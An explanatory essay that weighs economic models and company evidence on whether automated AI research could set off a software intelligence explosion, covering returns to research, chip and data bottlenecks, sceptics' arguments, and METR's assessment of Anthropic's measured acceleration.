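Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli estimates it from time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The evaluation group METR found that the longest time horizon among leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research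 work that people still do. He then removes the part of the trend that came from more computing power and estimates r for capability at 3.45.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both values were above 1 in 49% of the runs. He warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The more informative result is that efficiency was the weaker channel in 80% of the runs. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so measuring it better would do more to settle the question than better data on all the other inputs combined.

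The capability estimate is weaker than it looks because it assumes that only a task's length makes it hard for AI and that METR's tasks resemble AI research. Choosing which problem to work on may take an expert an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. If such tasks are common, people will remain necessary for longer than the time horizons imply, and capability could be the weaker channel after all. The model also leaves out the computing power that companies need for training and experiments.

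### Why the model fails before infinity

If r stays above 1, the feedback equation gives infinite software quality at a finite date. With the 17-month figure for a tenfold acceleration, that date is only about two months later, because the tenfold point always comes 90% of the way through the time to infinity. Ord does not take this literally and compares it to singularities in physics, which physicists often treat as signs that a theory has stopped describing the real system and that something it leaves out has become dominant. The equation could still describe much of the growth before that point well, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of an epidemic.

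The equation does not account for the time research takes. Ho and Whitfill imagine infinitely many copies of Radford working for five minutes. The equation implies infinite progress, but their first experiments would still be running. Some discoveries also have to come before others, however many researchers there are.

Ord makes this precise using the "generation time", the time one trip around the loop takes. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into a finite period. Each trip adds a finite amount to software quality, so quality stays finite, however large the gains. It can become infinite within a finite period only if the trips get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit.

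In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a case in which each improvement comes faster than the last. Suppose AIs doing research need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and after four years there have been infinitely many doublings. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between improvements can approach zero in practice, because every kind of improvement seems to need some minimum time.

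In the 17-month calculation, software quality is doubling about every two weeks by the ninth doubling. Training runs for the most advanced models can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every improvement required a new run of that length, each run would have to deliver about six doublings, or a 64-fold improvement, to keep up that pace. Otherwise, training would have to become much shorter, or most gains would have to come from changes that don't require a new model.

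If each improvement affects research only after a fixed delay, growth stays finite but can still be extraordinary. Li and colleagues calculated that when r is above 1, the logarithm of software quality eventually grows by a factor of r with each delay. With r at 1.39, a ten-billionfold improvement would become a roughly 80-trillionfold improvement after one more delay. People would find growth this fast about as hard to keep up with as a true singularity.

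Li and colleagues also modeled progress as separate improvements that arrive at random times instead of as smooth growth. Whether an explosion happens still depends only on whether r is above 1, but its date becomes uncertain. If each improvement makes software 10% better, Li and colleagues' formulas, with the exponents and starting pace that Chan and colleagues use, give an average of about 17 months until software quality reaches infinity, with a standard deviation of a little over two months. If each improvement doubles software quality, the average is 19 months and the standard deviation is seven months. The explosion's date is therefore much harder to predict when progress comes from a few large breakthroughs than when it comes from many small ones. Li and colleagues present such numbers as illustrations, not as forecasts.

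An explosion could also be well under way before anyone could be sure of it. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an ideal observer, who sees each one as it happens, would need to tell accelerating progress from steady progress. For improvements of 10% each and a 5% chance of error, their formula gives about 29. By then software would be about 15 times better, and roughly 11 of the 17 months would have passed. Real observers see much less than the ideal observer does, particularly if they are outside the company.

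### Where an explosion would level off

Software can't improve forever on a fixed set of chips, so r must eventually fall below 1. How much AI improves before then may matter more than whether r starts above 1. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the limit to be just above the level of a human researcher. Humans are probably just the first beings on Earth clever enough to do science, rather than the cleverest possible. Training AI systems that can replace researchers will also probably take far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests plenty of room for improvement.

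A limit on how far software can improve can prevent a large acceleration, even if r starts above 1. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.2, progress becomes ten times as fast once software has improved a millionfold. Suppose instead that software can improve at most a billionfold, or about 30 doublings, and that r falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after five doublings, and progress peaks at about 1.4 times its starting speed before slowing. If r starts at 1.9, it stays above 1 for 14 doublings, and progress peaks at about 17 times its starting speed.

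Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), built a model that includes such a limit, the initial jump from automation, and a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into one. These estimates rest partly on judgement, because nobody has measured how far away the limit is. Compressing between three and ten years of progress into one would be a dramatic acceleration, but it would end as software approached the limit.

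Ord describes how the whole process might look. Progress is steady at first, at a pace set by human researchers. It accelerates as AI takes over and each cycle of improvement gets shorter. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, progress becomes steady again, at a much faster pace, until the remaining software improvements run out.

The explosion might stop short of superintelligence. Besides the limits of the chips, Ord lists the limits of neural networks as a design and of the available training data. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems with answers that a computer can check, and abilities that are harder to score might improve far less. An explosion could therefore make AI vastly better at mathematics and programming, and much cheaper to run, but leave it worse than people at some of the work involved in making decisions.

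## What could slow or stop the feedback loop

The simplest form of the feedback equation has one input, research labour, which AI could supply in enormous amounts. But AI research also requires chips, human judgement, data and time. A shortage of any of these could keep progress from accelerating, even if past data suggest that r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes three ways a chip shortage alone could hold back the loop. A company might have too few chips to test ideas, to run its AI researchers, or to train the next model.

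### Computing power for experiments

An AI researcher with a new idea usually has to test it by training a model. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power for tests. How much this slows progress depends on whether extra researchers can substitute for chips or need more chips to be useful.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month. If research consists only of experiments, and each one takes one researcher, hiring 900 more people adds no research, because the chips still allow only 100 experiments. Economists would call the researchers and chips perfect complements. If a researcher's month of thought is instead worth as much as an experiment, the two are perfect substitutes, and the same hiring raises the laboratory's output from 200 units of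 research a month to 1,100.

Most real cases lie in between, and economists describe them with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero for perfect complements and infinite for perfect substitutes. The table shows how much total research effort grows when the number of researchers rises but the number of chips stays fixed, using a standard formula that weights both inputs equally.

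| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | no ceiling |

When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when the feedback loop could produce an explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires only r above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher, above 3 if chips have two thirds of the weight in research. If σ is below 1, ideas have to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

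They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by shifting heavily towards chips, chips must be a good substitute for people. On this measure σ is 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power went with about 2.6% more computing power per employee.

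Whitfill and Wu then measured chips differently. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Using the number of such experiments a company's chips could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

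Both answers come from the same history, in which companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. A single calculation became cheaper relative to wages over that period, which suggests that chips can replace people. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to wages. If companies spent a growing share on experiments even as the price rose, people probably can't replace those experiments.

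The 27 observations, one for each company in each year, can't show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio taken from a report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could badly distort the second estimate.

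The main reply to the chip problem is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size test. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and Chan and colleagues think that further research could improve the technique. A fixed advantage like this raises the limit that chips place on research but doesn't remove it. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests, or find improvements that need no tests. Otherwise automation would speed up research once, and progress would then depend largely on the supply of chips.

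### Tasks that people still have to do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 90 for programming and analysis, and 10 for people to decide what to study and whether to believe the results. If AI does the programming and analysis instantly, the project still takes 10 days. Research is then 10 times as fast, and making AI faster at those tasks adds nothing. If AI also learns to do half of the remaining work instantly, the project takes five days and research is 20 times as fast. Further gains depend on how quickly AI can take over the work people still do.

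The tenfold limit is too strict if a laboratory can make up for scarce human judgement with more AI work. For example, a researcher who has to choose the most promising of five ideas could have AI test all five. Tadepalli's model allows for this, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks. With unlimited AI labour, his formula gives a limit of about 370 times the original research capacity if 90% of tasks are automated, and about six times if half are. How much the remaining human tasks limit research therefore depends heavily on this elasticity, which nobody has measured well. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise identifies the strength of bottlenecks as one of three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field, along with the share of tasks AI performs and its productivity at them.

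In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates every task, but an explosion can still happen if the human share falls fast enough. Chan and colleagues say researchers have no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

### Training time and data

Even a laboratory with perfect AI researchers has to wait for its models to train, and the longest runs now take three months or more. If better software made training ten times as efficient, the laboratory could produce the same model in nine days or a much better one in the usual three months. It could not get both benefits in full, and an intelligence explosion needs models that are better and also arrive sooner.

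Long runs also make it harder to learn what works. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) describes pretraining as relatively hard for AI agents to improve, because each full-scale test is slow and expensive and may require deep human thought beforehand. Prompts and the programs around a model are much easier to improve, since agents can try thousands of variations cheaply. Companies can also keep improving a model after pretraining without starting again. These improvements would keep the feedback loop going between long runs, but Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far they can go.

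Data could run short before chips do. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 new internet data will arrive too slowly to keep AI improving even at today's pace, and that people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, companies have got around this by having a model generate many problems and attempted solutions, and a computer keep only those that pass a check. Companies also build virtual environments, much like video games, in which a model earns points for good results and can practise far more often than it could in the real world. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in four hours by this kind of practice.

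AI research suits this method fairly well, because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. Biology suits it less well, because feedback from living things is slow, noisy and expensive. The method is surely also less suited to running a ministry or negotiating a treaty, where results may take years to appear and people may never agree on what caused them. For this reason, Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating research and development is not enough to produce superintelligence in every field.

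People who expect a fast takeoff argue, as described in Transformer, that automated researchers would use artificial data to develop an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person. The resulting AI could then master new fields from a small number of real examples. That would remove most of the data problem, but the discovery may require a new approach to AI, and even millions of researchers might not make it soon. A shortage of data seems more likely to delay the spread of superhuman ability to other work than to stop AI from improving AI software.

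### The case that the loop is too weak

In September 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that the feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If the loop's strength is the amount of further improvement each improvement produces, then at a strength of 1, a 10% gain leads to another 10% gain, and so on indefinitely. At a fifth of that strength, 0.2, the same gain leads to a 2% gain, then 0.4%, and all the later gains together come to about 2.5%. AI would then keep improving only as long as people kept supplying more chips, money and ideas of their own.

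Naam's evidence comes largely from the AI companies. OpenAI's models needed human help on research tasks much shorter than their benchmark scores suggested they could handle alone. OpenAI also used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments per researcher would take roughly a thousand times as many tokens. Anthropic reports that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining its current pace, which suggests that some of AI's help goes into offsetting the growing difficulty of the work.

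The comparison of tokens with experiments is weaker evidence than it looks. Experiments need chips, which extra tokens don't supply, so the figures may reflect a shortage of computing power. A company short of chips might still have chosen better experiments. Token use may also have started from a very low level, when AI was doing little of the work.

A larger difficulty is that the loop's strength changes as AI takes over more tasks. Suppose AI does half the work on a project, at ten times human speed. Doubling the AI's speed would shorten the project by less than 5%, but would halve its length if AI did all the work. A loop that is five or ten times too weak when people do much of the research could therefore become strong enough once they do almost none of it. Chan and colleagues agree that the productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough for an explosion, but think newer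 systems are probably approaching that level.

Naam replies that fully autonomous researchers would face diminishing returns too. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once, over 88 hours, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, published afterward in October, Naam argues that such teams mainly solve problems faster, and that adding agents does much less to help them solve harder ones. In the clearest experiments so far, each tenfold increase in the number of agents improves performance by the same amount as the previous one, or less. If every doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last, returns that weak could not sustain an explosion. *Lossy self-improvement* likewise predicts that as companies add agents and computing power, more of the effort will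 go to waste and repetition.

This is a good objection to the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues, in which doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. It is less damaging to estimates of r, because economists derive them from the historical record, which already includes the effort human researchers waste by working in parallel and duplicating each other's work. For the objection to matter as much there, AI researchers would have to waste more effort this way than people do. They might, since copies of one model share the same knowledge and blind spots. Chan and colleagues also expect full automation to expand the research workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. No historical estimate covers growth that fast, so the returns could be much lower than in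 the past.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas point out that AI has been improving faster, but each unit of improvement has cost more than the last. Using a model of the feedback loop, they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. *Iron Makes Iron* reports a similar argument from sceptics of a METR study, which found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. The sceptics say the growth in the models' abilities seems to come from spending on computing power that is growing even faster.

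Models that produce an explosion also assume that ideas get harder to find, but they assume that the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty does. Forethought's analysis suggests that software has probably met that condition. Spending is also a poor measure of how hard ideas are to find, because companies spend much of their money on larger training runs. But if those runs drove much of the progress, then r, the return on research effort, is lower than it seems. Uncertainty about the role of chips therefore affects both sides of the argument.

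Progress in mathematics gives some reason to distrust extrapolations from today's weak loop. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that three years later AI solved a Millennium problem. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics because both have many discoveries within reach of a persistent researcher who can combine ideas from neighbouring fields, and both produce results that a computer can check. But mathematicians don't need a data centre to test each idea. Patel's comparison is strong if AI research consists mostly of thinking, but Naam is more likely to be right if it consists mostly of large experiments.

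### Chips, factories and robots

A software loop that stalls for lack of chips can restart when more chips arrive. AI could increase the supply by designing better chips, by helping factories make more of them, and eventually by controlling robots that build the factories, mines and power stations. It already helps engineers design chips. But each route depends on manufacturing or construction that typically takes years.

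Software and hardware feedback loops that would each fade on their own can still accelerate growth together, because their gains multiply. Suppose that r is only 0.6 for software and 0.6 for chips. If AI does the research in both fields, doubling total research effort produces 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of chip performance. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the product of the two, so it doubles 1.2 times, which is more than the one doubling needed to sustain the loop. Growth then accelerates, but only as fast as new chips can reach data centres.

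The economists Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek study such connections across a whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Either effect can help offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They find that automation can set off explosive growth even if some tasks remain hard to automate, provided it proceeds fast enough in both software and hardware. Korinek, who leads research at Anthropic, warns that fully automating AI research could lead to a growth explosion within three years (Cole 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*).

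The financial channel works only if money can buy more equipment. While chip factories are at full capacity, offering more for chips mostly raises their price. Patel expects computing power to become at least ten times as expensive in the coming years, and to become cheap again only when robots have taken over much of the supply chain.

Research outside software needs laboratories, materials and manual work as well as thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives thinking a weight of 0.7 in this kind of research and physical inputs 0.3, because labour makes up about 70% of spending on research and development. With these weights, a thousand times more thinking with the same equipment would yield about 126 times the research effort. But the formula sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 1, which assumes that more thinking can partly make up for a lack of equipment.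 If thinking is a poorer substitute than that, the gain would be much smaller until someone built more laboratories.

The same work predicts that rapid technological progress will lead to an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained rise in the rate of industrial growth. Nobody knows how fast this could be. During South Korea's economic miracle, one of the fastest on record, the country's stock of buildings, machines and other physical capital grew by about 13% a year at its peak, doubling every five and a half years. At that pace, an expansion that began in 2030 would multiply the stock about three and a half times by 2040.

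Robots might do better because they could build more robots, whereas South Korea had to train its workers. If robots and factories could produce new equipment worth as much as themselves each year, after allowing for wear, and their owners reinvested all of it, the stock would double annually and grow a thousandfold in a decade. Economic theory doesn't rule this out, since it sets no upper limit on how productive new machines can be. But the expansion would also need land, ore, electricity and permits, and its speed would be limited by whichever of these took longest to obtain.

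## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

Past data could not show whether AI research would speed itself up, partly because people did nearly all the research in those years. By 2026 the leading companies were using their own models throughout their research, so researchers could look for a speed-up directly. The most thorough attempt is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason.

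### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They saw test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) quotes the full list. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests.

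The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one score. The index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR then looked at how fast the scores rose. For models that never went on sale, METR used the day when most Anthropic employees could start using them as the launch date.

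The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year, the company made about two years of progress at the old pace. An important part of the evidence comes from three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's earlier estimate was 1.7 and that METR's is higher because it includes newer models.

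The interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well, as Brinsa reports. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

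A more basic problem is that each point on the scale may not represent the same amount of ability. Suppose a company's models score 100 one year, 110 the next and 130 the year after. The pace of progress has doubled only if a point represents as much extra ability near 130 as near 100. If the later points represent half as much, the pace hasn't changed. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps. An index that rises twice as fast is therefore only indirect evidence about how fast ability is growing.

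Based on the index and other internal evidence, most of the METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though some disagreed. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which leaves hiring, new data, research breakthroughs and AI itself. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the counterargument that a hiring spree or a single breakthrough might start an acceleration but would not keep it going for this long. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026.

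If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. If the rate rose only to 1.3, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.2. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff have not agreed on a figure.

So far, AI contributes mostly by helping people. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip certain experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. METR also heard of early signs that AI is working more independently in some parts of model training.

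Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them.

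The earlier public record had also lagged behind the private one. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

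### Why a twelvefold productivity gain does not mean twelvefold progress

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double the gain they had reported for the Mythos 5 model a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if every answer was accurate, research would not move 12 times as fast.

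Suppose a researcher takes two days to program an experiment, which then runs for three days. If AI makes the programming 12 times as fast, it takes a sixth of a day, and the whole cycle shrinks from five days to a little over three, which is about 1.6 times as fast. The researcher can prepare other experiments while waiting, but those compete for the same chips.

The standard formula for combining researchers and chips gives a similar answer for a whole company. If the elasticity of substitution is 1 and chips carry two thirds of the weight, then 12 times the labour on the same chips produces about 2.3 times the research effort (12^(1/3)). A 1.7-fold increase in effort requires labour to become about five times as productive. Individual researchers can therefore become much more productive while their company improves its models only twice as fast.

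The personal gains are probably also smaller than people report. Someone who works faster often spends some of the saved time on things that matter less. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of the work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. On one question, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

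A large estimate of AI's productivity gain also has implications that few people would accept. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour, including their thinking, writing and meetings. The post describes this equivalence as very unlikely.

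### What happened to the finding that AI slows developers down

Self-reports can be wrong even about whether AI speeds work up or slows it down. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

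Those tools are now far out of date, and METR has been unable to repeat the trial properly. It began a second one in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR doesn't trust the results. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and if those who benefit most from AI stay away, the trial underestimates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and developers who run several AI agents at once can't say accurately how long each task took.

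The 2025 result is therefore poor evidence about how AI affects programmers today, though it is still good evidence that skilled people can misjudge AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. That is a reason to discount the Slack polls. In May 2026, METR had similarly criticized a staff survey that Anthropic used in an earlier risk report, citing its small sample and the framing of its questions.

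### Code output at Anthropic and OpenAI

Counts of code don't rely on self-assessment, but they are a less direct measure of research progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day into its working software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality.

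METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code. Using standard economic models, and assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The gain is well below eightfold because coding is only part of a researcher's work. In a simple model where coding and all other work contribute equally to output, an eightfold increase in coding alone multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If coding contributes a third, output doubles. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the one about concise code is doubtful, since an AI that can produce any amount of code has little reason to keep it short.

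Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This task matters for AI research, but engineers have already spent years tuning the company's real training code, so that code probably has much less room for improvement.

Estimates for OpenAI are lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from before Mythos was announced, estimated that research engineering had sped up about 1.6 times at both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. Naam used OpenAI's own count of experiments per researcher, which had also grown 1.6-fold, to argue that the feedback loop is weak. Neither number is directly comparable with METR's 1.9, which describes how fast the models improve. An engineering speed-up of 1.6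 would normally speed up model progress by less, because engineering is only one input.

### The time horizon and its limits

Benchmark scores have no natural unit, so METR introduced the time horizon to express AI ability in human working time. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to its results to estimate its time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Task length is the time a person needs, and a model may finish a ten-hour task in a few minutes.

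The horizon is much shorter if the work has to be dependable. In early 2026, the most advanced model succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that take an expert about 70 minutes.

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. In early 2026 it added longer tasks to its set, removed flawed ones, and estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. Tadepalli used this newer doubling time. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revised data, put the latest pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every 110 days.

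This progress is making the horizon harder to measure. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its February 2026 progress report. Suppose a model completes 80% of eight-hour tasks, or odds of four to one. If each doubling of task length halves the odds, they become even after two doublings, so the horizon is 32 hours. If each doubling cuts the odds by only 30%, the horizon is about 128 hours. Finding out which is right requires tasks longer than eight hours.

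Longer tasks are expensive to create. Having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If a model's horizon grew tenfold a year, it would quadruple in about seven months, so the new tasks might be useful for less than a year.

### Naam's case against the benchmark charts

Even a perfectly measured horizon describes only test tasks that a computer can score, and real work is often less clearly defined. In a March 2026 study summarised in METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark.

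In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam argues that this gap is large and growing. Naam compares forecasts based on benchmarks with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that real research at both companies is far messier than the benchmarks and that AI can handle only much shorter pieces of it. The length of task that AI completes inside OpenAI with 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October than predicted by METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario, an influential forecast of a fast takeoff. Naam attributes the gap to how benchmarks are built, because they need tasks with a clear right answer, which excludes much of what makes real work difficult.

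The claim about growth matters far more than the claim about level. Suppose AI's horizon on real work is an eighth of its horizon on benchmarks, and both double every 131 days. The horizon on real work is then three doublings behind, which would delay a forecast by about 13 months without changing what it predicts. But if the horizon on real work doubles only half as often, the delay keeps growing, and benchmark charts become useless for predicting when research will be automated.

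Naam's evidence for slower growth covers four months at one company. Tasks may have become harder over that time, because people give better models harder work, and the success rate would then understate the improvement. Requiring an 80% success rate is reasonable for work that has to be dependable, but a lower rate is enough when an answer is much easier to check than to produce, as in much of programming.

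Some evidence points the other way. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. METR also found signs that its index sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. The coding figures come from Anthropic, however, and Naam has some reason to complain that the company has published less detailed data than OpenAI.

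METR's main finding and Naam's can both be true, because METR found faster improvement on well-specified tasks and Naam's objection concerns all other work. If Naam is right, AI could automate programming and run experiments while people still set the pace of AI research.

### A lasting acceleration or a one-time jump

If an index that normally gains 10 points a year gains 20 in one year, the cause could be a one-time jump, a lasting speed-up or a strengthening feedback loop. The next year, it would gain 10 points after a one-time jump, 20 with a lasting speed-up and more than 20 with a strengthening loop. One year of data can't distinguish the three, and METR's data extend only a year past October 2025. A one-time jump of this size would bring the whole schedule forward by a year. A permanent doubling would fit 28 years of progress at the old pace into the 14 years from the end of 2026 to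 the end of 2040. A strengthening loop could produce far more by then.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers whether Mythos Preview was a one-off that only looked like a trend, produced by an unusually large training run. If so, later models should have fallen back towards the earlier trend. METR's data on the three newer models make this explanation less likely and a lasting change more plausible.

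A new training method could produce a longer but still temporary acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fitting. By April, three of four measures of AI ability showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Companies produce these models with reinforcement learning. Raising that method's share of a company's training compute from 1% to 50% gives it 50 times as much computing power without any new chips, but the company cannot repeat that increase. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Fast progress after that would count against this explanation.

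Revenue is a useful check because it doesn't depend on benchmarks, but it can also mislead. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of the total. If revenue growth levels off at Anthropic's usual rate, the speedup will have come from a change in market share, not from acceleration inside either company.

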